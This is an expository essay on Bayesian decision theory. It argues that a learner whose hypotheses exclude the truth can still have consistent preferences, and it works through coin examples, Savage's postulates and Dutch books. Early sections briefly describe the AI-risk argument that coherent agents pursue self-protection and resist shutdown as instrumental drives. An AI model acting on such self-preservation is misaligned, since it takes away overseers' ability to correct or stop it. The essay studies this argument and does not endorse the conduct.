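# Wrong models and inconsistent preferences: why a misspecified Bayesian learner is not thereby an incoherent agent

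## Two separate failings: a wrong model and inconsistent preferences

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world and revises them by a fixed rule as observations come in. The learner is misspecified when the truth is not among its hypotheses. No amount of evidence can then lead it to the truth, because the rule only moves probability among the hypotheses it started with. An incoherent agent has a different defect: its preferences or beliefs conflict with each other, as when a person would pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa, and cocoa for tea.

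The claim at issue is that an agent can have a wrong model of the world that no evidence will correct and still choose consistently. This matters for the debate over advanced AI because, in a well-known argument, consistent goal pursuit leads to dangerous conduct such as resisting shutdown. If a wrong model made an agent incoherent, that argument would lose much of its force, because real agents have wrong models.

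### The basic terms

An agent's environment is whatever produces its observations, including those its own actions bring about. A hypothesis is a candidate description of the environment that gives a probability to each possible next observation. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the agent gives nonzero weight, and the prior is how it spreads that weight before seeing any data. Suppose a woman takes a coin from a drawer that, as far as she knows, holds equal numbers of fair and two-headed coins. Her hypothesis class has two members, and her prior gives each 1/2.

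Bayes' rule tells her how to revise. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

If the coin lands heads, the probability that it has two heads rises to (1 × 1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. If it lands tails, that probability drops to zero. The formula multiplies by the prior, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the coin is really weighted to land heads nine times in ten, a possibility she has never considered, she will become certain at the first tails that it is fair, and no later run of heads will change her mind.

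Her situation is non-realizable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines realizability as the assumption that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Game theorists say such a prior has a "grain of truth", which can be tiny. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a rival framework called infra-Bayesianism, cites Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that, given a grain of truth, a learner's predictions eventually match what happens, as long as it keeps to the same way of acting. The learner may still be wrong about what would have happened had it acted otherwise. The theorem does not apply without a grain of truth.

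Choice needs one more ingredient, a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The expected utility of an action is the average of those scores, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

Suppose a man thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. He assigns utility 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 0 to a wet one, and 8 to a walk with the umbrella in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 7, so he carries it. If he lives in a desert where it never rains, he carries it needlessly every day, but his choices are still consistent, because expected utility is calculated from his own probabilities. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) likewise defines a utility maximizer as an agent that always takes the action that scores best by its utility function, given whatever beliefs it has.

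An agent is coherent if all its preferences fit expected-utility maximization for some utility function and some single probability function updated by Bayes' rule. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro relied on the theorem behind this idea in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that an agent that does not behave this way can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own standards. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. The theorem does not require the agent's subjective probability distribution to be correct.

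The last term is the convergent instrumental subgoal, a means to so many ends that agents with quite different goals will want it. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies drives and includes self-protection and acquiring resources among them. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stay switched on, even if it places no value on survival itself, because it can't play when it is off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the general thesis more carefully, arguing that some intermediate objectives raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

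### A learner that is always wrong and never inconsistent

Consider a learner that watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with some fixed but unknown bias. It starts out treating all biases as equally likely. Bayes' rule then boils down to a formula that goes back to Laplace:

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{\text{heads so far} + 1}{\text{flips so far} + 2}.$$

The coin actually alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses this sequence as a simple case of misspecification. The learner also guesses each flip, choosing the side it thinks is more likely, or tails if it thinks both are equally likely.

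| Flip | Heads so far | Learner's probability of heads | Guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | tails | heads |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | heads | tails |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | tails | heads |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | heads | tails |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | tails | heads |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | heads | tails |

The pattern repeats forever. Before every odd-numbered flip, heads and tails are level, the learner predicts tails, and the coin shows heads. Before flip number 2*k*, heads are one ahead, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1), the learner predicts heads, and the coin shows tails. The estimate tends to 1/2, which is the best approximation in the hypothesis class. Every prediction is wrong, yet before each flip the learner assigns a probability of at least one half to being right, even after a thousand straight failures.

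The record of failure does not disturb the learner because it assumes the flips are independent, so their order carries no information and only the number of heads counts. It gives each of the 252 sequences with five heads in ten flips the same prior probability, 1 in 2,772, so strict alternation is no more surprising to it than any of the others.

If we add the hypothesis "strict alternation, heads first" to the class with a prior of one in a million, and leave the utility function and updating rule unchanged, then after twenty flips the new hypothesis is nearly four times as probable as all the others combined, and the learner guesses correctly from then on. The original learner failed because its class left out the correct hypothesis. Its beliefs and choices were coherent throughout, since its probabilities for heads and tails always added to one, it always guessed a side it thought at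 least as likely as the other, and it updated by Bayes' rule.

The learner is wrong every time only because of a contrived rule for breaking ties. If it predicted "heads" whenever the count was level, it would be right half the time, and if it picked at random at those points, it would be right about a quarter of the time. In all three cases, it has the same wrong model and its preferences are equally consistent.

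Bayesian updating gives a weak guarantee even when the model is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant explain it by treating hypotheses as experts and probabilities as trust in them. If a learner gives expert *h* an initial trust of π(*h*), its total log loss will never exceed that expert's by more than −log π(*h*). Each observation adds −log *p* to the log loss, where *p* is the probability assigned to it beforehand. This bound does not apply directly to the coin learner, which spreads its trust over a continuum of biases, but a direct calculation gives a similar result. On 1,000 alternating flips, the learner loses about 1,005 bits, while an expert certain that the coin is fair loses exactly 1,000. The learner therefore does nearly as well as its class allows, though someone who expected strict alternation would lose nothing.

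The learner does worse on other sequences. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also describes a coin that shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The estimate from Laplace's formula never converges on this sequence. It swings between roughly 2/3 and 1/3, and at the end of each run it favours the side that won't appear at all in the next run. The learner has no good approximation to converge on, but its preferences are still as consistent as before.

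### Why the real world falls outside the hypothesis class

Starting with a wider class would fix the alternating coin. But no class an actual agent could work with seems wide enough for the world, so the problem does not seem limited to trick cases like these coins.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that to act well on a prior, an agent has to find a roughly optimal way of behaving for each hypothesis in it. This usually means that the hypotheses must take little computation to simulate, but the agent has no grounds to assume that the true environment does too. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They hold it with probability one because all their hypotheses have low computational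 complexity.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, includes every computable environment in its hypothesis class, which is the obvious way to avoid a wrong model. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Even this class is not broad enough, since, as Kosoy notes, a world that contains another AIXI is not a computable environment.

The agent is also part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, and to model it in every detail she would have to model herself in every detail too.

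This argument is weaker than it looks if it is only about size, because a program can contain a full description of its own source code (programmers call such programs quines), so a part can in some sense describe the whole. The agent runs into trouble when it has to work out what the description implies. An agent that predicts its own choice by simulating itself must also simulate the simulation, and so on without end. In Kosoy's version of the problem, nobody can give you a reliable prediction of what you will do, because you may hear it and do the opposite.

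Other agents raise the same problem. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, neither computation finishes. The one exception is in Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which constructs a class of environments where Bayesian agents have a grain of truth about one another, even when they are equally powerful. The construction uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device and that randomize where a definite answer would produce a paradox. Demski and Garrabrant object that the agents need unlimited processing power, and Kosoy adds that they must all share the same oracle, as if someone had designed them together. The result is a valuable existence proof, but it doesn't show what ordinary agents can expect.

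A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned in the comments whether a learner must be able to simulate a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns a number. The learner knows that the number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are intractable to compute for large networks. But the learner can submit a network of *n* points that are all linked to one another. If the function returns *n*, the first hypothesis is true, and the learner has found this out with one query and without simulating either hypothesis.

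The reply beneath the comment grants the point but calls it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived examples, nobody is likely to find a hypothesis class that people can write down in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. This seems right, but it is a judgement of plausibility rather than a proven result.

More hardware might not help either. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which an agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment and making it larger also makes the world it has to model larger.

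Realizability, the condition that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses, can hold in closed domains. Alexei can hold the rules of a video game in his head, and a hypothesis class of biased coins contains the truth when the data really come from a biased coin. But for an agent in the physical world, the safe assumption is that none of its hypotheses is true.

### Four combinations

Misspecification is a mismatch between an agent's hypotheses and the world, whereas incoherence is a conflict among the agent's own attitudes, which one could in principle find without looking at the world. An agent can therefore have either failing alone, both, or neither.

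| | Preferences consistent | Preferences inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** (the truth is in the hypothesis class) | The Laplace learner watches a coin that really does have a fixed bias. Its estimate converges to that bias and it backs the likelier side. | Omohundro's traveller has an accurate map and knows the price of fuel, but prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. |
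| **Model wrong** (the truth is not in the hypothesis class) | The same learner watches the alternating coin. | The same traveller also takes it as certain that the roads are free, and puts every toll he pays down to a clerk's mistake. |

Cells in the same column differ in the world, or in what the agent can conceive of, but not in the agent's preferences. For example, the Laplace learner in the upper left cell and the one below it could run identical code.

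An agent will not necessarily fix its incoherent preferences, just as it will not necessarily add a missing hypothesis. Grace imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to that of pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she does not know.

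### How limited computation causes both failings

People probably confuse these two distinct failings partly because they tend to have the same cause in real agents. An agent with limited computing power has to leave out some hypotheses, which gives it a wrong model. It also cannot work out all the consequences of its beliefs, which makes it inconsistent.

An agent that accepts the ordinary rules of arithmetic might give a probability of 1/10 to the claim that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. This seems reasonable, since it has not done the calculation. But the rules it accepts already fix the digit, so they imply that the probability should be zero or one. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty and trace it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The agent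 must either use probabilities it cannot compute or accept inconsistent ones. If its probabilities are inconsistent, someone who has worked out more of the consequences of the rules can offer it bets that it is sure to lose, and its plans on one day may work against its plans on the next.

Others reach the same conclusion with shorter arguments. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* begins by noting that one could assign probabilities to infinitely many propositions, and questions whether anyone can be expected to update them all after each new piece of evidence. Grace observes that utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical thing with goals, including people, is at best what she calls a pseudo-agent. Kosoy draws a milder conclusion from human irrationality. People who learn of an inconsistency in their behaviour tend to correct it if the stakes justify the effort,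 and she takes this as a sign that much of the inconsistency comes from limited computation or information, or from noise, rather than from what people fundamentally want.

The two failings are separate even if they have a common cause. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that knows the true physics of its universe and the exact starting conditions, but can work out the consequences only very roughly. Its beliefs would be inconsistent even though its model was right.

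The coin learner is the reverse case. It needs only two counters and a division, and its probabilities never conflict, largely because its hypothesis class is so limited. If its hypotheses were closer to the complexity of the world, it would eventually hold some whose implications it could not finish computing. For an agent with little computing power, reducing one failing can therefore worsen the other, since a crude model is much easier to hold consistently than a good one.

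## Why the consistency axioms do not require a true model

The coin learner of the previous section was wrong at every flip and consistent throughout, but one example doesn't settle the general question. Decision theorists define consistency with lists of axioms about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one in 1944 for choices where the odds are given, and the statistician Leonard Savage published another in 1954 for choices where the agent has to supply its own. No axiom in either list refers to the agent's actual environment.

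### Preferences among lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered lotteries, which yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Write $A \preceq B$ if the agent finds *B* at least as good as *A*, $A \prec B$ if it strictly prefers *B*, and $A \sim B$ if it finds them equally good. Let $\{pA, (1-p)B\}$ be the lottery that yields *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their axioms as follows:

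- Completeness: for any *A* and *B*, either $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.
- Continuity: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \sim B$ for some *p*. Some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the option in the middle.
- Independence: if $A \preceq B$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \preceq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$ for any *C* and *p*. Mixing the same thing into both options does not reverse the preference.

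Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

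Transitivity and independence require an agent with certain preferences to have certain others. Completeness and continuity require certain comparisons to exist. None of these axioms depends on whether Cardiff is as nice as the woman imagines.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had objective odds in mind, like those of a casino wheel, but their axioms govern only how an agent ranks lotteries with given odds. The axioms don't require the agent to know which lottery it faces. A gambler who believes a loaded wheel is fair can rank all lotteries consistently and still be wrong about which one the casino is offering.

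### Savage's postulates

Most choices don't come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge for herself how far they apply today. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), von Neumann and Morgenstern assume objective probabilities and derive subjective utility, whereas Savage derives subjective probability and subjective utility together.

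Savage starts with a set of states (ways the world might be) and a set of outcomes. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, going out without an umbrella assigns a miserable walk to rain and a pleasant one to dry weather. An event is a set of states. The act $f_E h$ has the outcomes of $f$ if event $E$ happens and those of $h$ if it doesn't. An event is null if the agent never cares what an act yields there, which in effect means the agent is certain the event won't happen.

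| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | $\preceq$ is complete and transitive | The agent can put all acts in order. |
| P2 | If $f_E h \preceq g_E h$, then $f_E k \preceq g_E k$ | Where two acts have the same outcomes, those outcomes don't affect which act is better. |
| P3 | If *E* is not null, $X_E h \preceq Y_E h$ exactly when $X \preceq Y$ | A better outcome is better in whatever state it comes. |
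| P4 | If $X' \prec X$, $Y' \prec Y$ and $X_F X' \preceq X_E X'$, then $Y_F Y' \preceq Y_E Y'$ | Which event the agent would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize. |
| P5 | $f \prec g$ for some *f* and *g* | The agent is not indifferent to everything. |
| P6 | If $f \prec g$, then for any *X* the states divide into finitely many events such that putting *X* into *f* or *g* on any one of them leaves $f \prec g$ | Some events are so unlikely that nothing attached to them would change the choice. |

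P2 usually goes by the name of the sure-thing principle, although Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used the name for an informal idea behind both P2 and P3. P5 and P6 are there mainly to make the mathematics work. Savage proved that the preferences of an agent satisfying all six fit expected-utility maximization with exactly one probability function. (With infinitely many outcomes he needed one more axiom.)

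Savage's theory has a set of states but no symbol for the actual one. The economist Ken Binmore (2017) concludes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that this leaves the accuracy of an agent's probabilities "entirely hanging in the air". He imagines a roulette player, Alice, who knows the objective odds but bets consistently as if they were different because she feels lucky. He argues that if her bets satisfy Savage's axioms, her probabilities are no less respectable than anyone else's.

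Many philosophers would say Alice is irrational. They accept what David Lewis called the Principal Principle, which requires an agent's degrees of belief to match the objective chances where such chances exist. But Savage's axioms don't contain this requirement. Even if we added a requirement to match *known* chances, Alice would violate it but an ordinary misspecified learner would not, because the learner doesn't know the chances it gets wrong.

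### Checking an arbitrary prior

Averaging a Bayesian learner's hypotheses, weighted by its prior, produces a single probability function *P*. Let *P* be any such function and *u* any bounded utility function, and suppose the learner ranks acts by

$$U(f) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

so that $f \preceq g$ exactly when $U(f) \le U(g)$. The bound on *u* matters when there are infinitely many states, because otherwise the sum may be infinite or have no value at all.

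P1 holds because each act now has a number, and numbers are completely and transitively ordered. For P2, we subtract:

$$U(g_E h) - U(f_E h) = \sum_{s \in E} P(s)\,[u(g(s)) - u(f(s))].$$

The act *h* has dropped out, so replacing it with *k* changes nothing, and the preference stays as it was. For P3, put the constant outcomes *X* and *Y* in place of *f* and *g*. The difference becomes $P(E)\,[u(Y) - u(X)]$, which has the same sign as $u(Y) - u(X)$ as long as *P(E)* is above zero. For P4,

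$$U(X_E X') - U(X_F X') = [P(E) - P(F)]\,[u(X) - u(X')].$$

The second bracket is positive for any prize worth having, so only the comparison between *P(E)* and *P(F)* counts.

The last two postulates restrict the learner a little. P5 fails if *u* gives everything the same value. P6 requires that the state space can be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability under *P*, which is impossible with only a handful of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a standard remedy of splitting each state further by the outcomes of a long series of coin tosses. Once the events are small enough, changing an act on one of them changes the act's expected utility by less than the gap between *f* and *g*, again because *u* is bounded.

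For lotteries, independence holds because mixing *C* into both sides multiplies the difference $U(B) - U(A)$ by *p*. Continuity holds because if $U(A) < U(C)$, the required *p* is $[U(C) - U(B)] / [U(C) - U(A)]$. If *A* and *C* are equally good, any *p* works.

Let *Q* be the true probabilities. *Q* does not appear in any of these lines, so every step would still hold if we replaced it with any other process, including one to which the learner gives no weight.

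P2 is plausible only if the states don't depend on the act, but a learner's environment, unlike Savage's weather, may react to what the learner does. The encyclopedia's example of this problem is a smoker deciding whether to quit. Her lifespan can't serve as the state, because smoking affects it, but her body's tendency to react to smoking can. So a learner's states have to be complete accounts of how the environment would respond to each course of action. The proof holds even if all these accounts are false.

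The proof uses only the easy direction of the theory, from expected-utility maximization to the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's also cover the harder direction, from the axioms to a utility function and, in Savage's case, a probability function too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities derived from an agent's preferences may not be what it actually believes, but this doesn't affect a proof that starts from the agent's beliefs. The proof also doesn't rely on the claim that agents who violate the axioms will be exploited. EJT argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes that claim.

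### Sticking to a plan

So far the learner has made one choice at one time. An agent that chooses again after seeing evidence could satisfy the axioms at each choice and still undo what it had planned earlier, but updating by Bayes' rule prevents this.

Suppose the coming observation will be one of $E_1, \dots, E_n$, each with positive probability. A plan names an act $f_i$ for each. Its expected utility beforehand is

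$$U(\text{plan}) = \sum_{i} P(E_i) \sum_{s \in E_i} P(s \mid E_i)\,u(f_i(s)).$$

The inner sum is the expected utility of $f_i$ after updating on $E_i$. Each observation contributes its own term, so the best plan assigns to each observation the act with the highest expected utility after updating on it. The agent therefore still wants to carry out its plan when the observation arrives.

The woman who drew a coin from a drawer thinks it equally likely to be fair or two-headed, but it actually lands heads nine times in ten. After the first flip, she can play a game on the second, winning one point for heads and losing two for tails. If the first flip lands heads, her probability of heads on the second rises to 5/6, and the game is worth half a point to her. If it lands tails, she becomes certain that the coin is fair, and the game is worth minus half a point to her. Her best plan is to play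 only after heads. Before the first flip, this plan is worth 3/8 of a point to her, compared with 1/4 for always playing and nothing for never playing. If the first flip lands tails, she follows the plan and declines to play.

She is wrong to decline, since the game is worth 0.7 points whatever the first flip shows. Suppose her sister has the same prior and makes the same plan, but doesn't update and still gives heads a probability of 3/4 after seeing tails. The game then looks worth a quarter of a point to her, so she plays, against her own plan. The inconsistent sister averages 0.7 points and the consistent woman 0.63, but only because the sister's failure to update happens to cancel part of the error in the prior.

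Savage justified Bayes' rule in a similar way. In Binmore's account, Savage assumed that an agent who learns that *F* has happened keeps the preferences it already had between acts that give the same outcome whenever *F* fails. Updating this way preserves consistency, but it does not guarantee accuracy for a misspecified learner, whose prior lacks the grain of truth that convergence theorems require.

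### Right odds, inconsistent preferences

The converse is easier to prove. Give Omohundro's traveller the true probability of everything that bears on his choices, and write his circular preferences as $A \prec B$, $B \prec C$ and $C \prec A$. If any probability function and utility function represented these preferences, we would have

$$U(A) < U(B) < U(C) < U(A),$$

which would make *U(A)* smaller than itself. Putting the true probabilities into *U* doesn't help, because no probabilities do.

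People who know the odds perfectly also break the axioms in subtler ways than having cyclic preferences. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
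| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure. They also prefer L3 to L4, where they may well get nothing in any case. By the expected-utility formula, the first preference requires

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

while the second requires the reverse. L1 and L2 differ from each other only on the first 34 tickets, and there they match L3 and L4 exactly, so this is a violation of independence and of P2.

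When Allais put the problem to Savage in Paris, Savage gave inconsistent answers and then revised them. The problem stated the odds, so he can't have been correcting a mistaken model. Many people still think his original answers are reasonable, but they dispute the independence axiom, not the odds.

Binmore gives the example of physicists, who keep both quantum theory and relativity because each predicts so well in its own domain, even though the two contradict each other where they overlap. Physicists would like a consistent theory, but they won't give up accuracy to get one.

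### Observations with probability zero

An agent can be consistent while holding a false model, but Bayes' rule gives no answer when the agent sees something to which it had assigned probability zero, because the rule divides by the probability of the evidence. Suppose someone is certain that every coin in a drawer is two-headed. If one of the coins lands tails, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

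Savage's postulates don't constrain what she does next. Tails was a null event for her, so she was indifferent between any two acts that differed only if the coin landed tails, and P3 explicitly excludes null events. The formula for plans gives zero weight to whatever she intended to do after tails. Anything she does after that flip is therefore compatible with her having been coherent before it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory doesn't constrain her either, since it leaves propositions with zero probability out of the preference ordering.

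A possible repair is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Binmore mentions proposals of this kind by Rényi and Popper. The agent can then have definite beliefs about what would follow from something it considers impossible. But somebody has to specify those beliefs separately, because the original prior doesn't determine them.

A misspecified learner need not run into this problem. Laplace's formula always gives both heads and tails a probability above zero, so the coin learner can be wrong forever and never see something it thought impossible. The problem can arise when hypotheses make definite predictions. If a learner's only hypotheses are "always heads" and "strict alternation, heads first", the sequence heads, tails, tails rules out both. If it also gave a little weight to the hypothesis that the flips are random, every finite sequence would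 have positive probability and Bayes' rule would always apply, even if all three hypotheses were false.

Null events also cause a milder problem with choices made in advance. An agent may be indifferent between two acts and choose the one that is worse on a null event and no better anywhere else. This violates none of Savage's postulates. Ruling it out requires assigning positive probability to every possible set of circumstances, a condition that appears in the complete class theorem, which EJT describes. This requirement does link a kind of consistency to the contents of the hypothesis class, and it affects which bets an agent will take.

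### Small worlds

Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds and said that using it elsewhere would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that he quoted. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer who can use geometry to find the soup can that uses the least tin with one designing a flight control system for conditions it cannot fully foresee.

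A small world leaves out most detail (the event "it rains" covers many different afternoons), so it isn't obvious what would make a model of one true. A natural answer is that a model is true at a given level of detail if it gives the events at that level the same probabilities as the real process does. "This coin is fair and its flips are independent" can then be true, even though it leaves out how the coin is tossed and the air currents. Whether a learner is misspecified therefore depends partly on how much detail its hypotheses are meant to capture. The argument that every real agent's hypotheses are false is strongest for complete descriptions of the world, and weaker for limited claims like the one about the coin.

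Describing outcomes in too little detail can also make preferences look inconsistent. Someone who prefers lemonade to cocoa on hot days and cocoa to lemonade on cold ones violates P3 if the outcomes are just "lemonade" and "cocoa". The violation disappears once the outcomes include the weather. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Savage requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, and these now include impossible ones, such as drinking lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. An agent that had no concept of weather, however, would give each drink a single value, so its preferences would be consistent even though its model was poorer.

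The more serious problem arises when something happens that the agent's states don't include, as in Binmore's example of the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Savage's ideal agent avoids such surprises by doing all its thinking beforehand, which nobody can do for the world at large. It asks what it would believe after every possible course of events, adjusts the answers until they are consistent, and only then derives a prior from them. Bayes' rule merely saves it from having to remember all the answers.

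An agent that is taken by surprise has to add new states to its model, and Bayes' rule provides no method for doing so. Binmore proposes keeping the old probabilities and giving new events only a lower and an upper bound. For example, if an urn holds ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in an unknown proportion, an agent that had only distinguished red from not red would put the probability of drawing white between 0 and 2/3. Binmore concedes that the resulting theory is quite far from expected utility. So an agent with a wrong model can remain coherent if it never enlarges the model, but it may stop being coherent if it discovers the model is too small and enlarges it in this way.

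Savage's restriction therefore counts against treating coherence as a sign of good judgement. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that an expected-utility analysis only compares a decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, a comparison that may or may not be convincing. An agent that treats a large world as a small one might rely on a very bad comparison. This would make it unwise, but the proof that its preferences satisfy the axioms would still hold.

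### Knowing every consequence

The proof also assumed what philosophers call logical omniscience, which no physical agent has. It treated *P* as a function on sets of states, so two descriptions of the same set automatically get the same probability, even if it would take a century of computation to discover that they describe the same set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern need a version of this assumption too, because they treat a half chance of a half chance of a prize as a quarter chance. Real people don't always see that the two are equivalent. Binmore reports that Halevy, in an experiment published in 2007, screened out subjects who couldn't simplify compound lotteries, and Binmore thinks expected-utility theory needs some such filter to predict behaviour reasonably well.

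Savage pointed out that someone who must bet money on a remote digit of pi has to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replies that the difficulty applies to logical consequence in general.

The proof therefore doesn't establish that a bounded agent is fully consistent, but this isn't because the agent's model is wrong. Suppose two learners watch the digits of pi appear on a screen. One doesn't know where the digits come from and treats them as random draws with unknown frequencies. It can easily calculate a probability for any later digit, even though its model is wrong. The other correctly models them as the digits of pi but can't give a consistent probability for a digit too far along for it to compute.

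## Whether a misspecified learner can be led into losing bets

Decision theorists have long treated willingness to accept a losing set of bets, known as a Dutch book, as the mark of an incoherent agent. A learner with a wrong model will also accept bets that a better-informed person knows to be bad. This is the strongest objection to separating misspecification from incoherence, because if wrong models expose an agent to Dutch books, misspecification seems to be a kind of incoherence.

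Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as losing. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani prove that, with one exception, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule on a wrong model cannot be led into bets that lose whatever happens. It can still be led into bets that lose on average.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

In work published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti pointed out that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, and philosophers still argue about what he meant to show. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. He will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is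 true, and another 51 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. He spends $1.02 on tickets that together will pay exactly a dollar.

Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem in 1955. If an agent evaluates every bet with the same probability function and accepts only bets it expects to gain from, it expects to gain from all of them together, so the total can't be a loss in every case. The philosopher Alan Hajek calls degrees of belief "incoherent" when a set of bets exists that guarantees a net loss. On his usage, the two theorems together imply that degrees of belief are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

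David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief over time, and Paul Teller published Lewis's result in 1973. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) works through a case with three bets, retold here with an example about the weather. A woman thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the barometer will fall, and a 0.5 chance of rain if it does. If it falls, though, she will raise her probability of rain to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this sells her a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if the barometer falls. He also pays her 50 cents for her promise to pay him a dollar if it rains, but this deal is called off if the barometer doesn't fall. If it does fall, he sells her his own promise to pay a dollar if it rains, for 60 cents.

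| What happens | Wager 1 | Wager 2 | Wager 3 | Total in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer doesn't fall | −2 | lapses | no offer | −2 |
| Barometer falls, rain | +8 | −50 | +40 | −2 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | +8 | +50 | −60 | −2 |

The bookmaker profits without knowing anything about the weather, because she sells at one price and plans to buy back at a higher one. If she updated by Bayes' rule, the two prices would be the same.

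J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) that this argument is invalid, because the theorems behind it need substantial assumptions about what evidence the agent might get. In the standard setting, each state can produce only one of the possible pieces of evidence. "The barometer falls" and "the barometer doesn't fall" fit this pattern, but much real evidence doesn't. A sick patient, for example, may test positive or negative. Catonini and Lanzani allow for this, so an agent in their setting can be wrong about how often each state produces each piece of evidence.

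### States, evidence and two kinds of book

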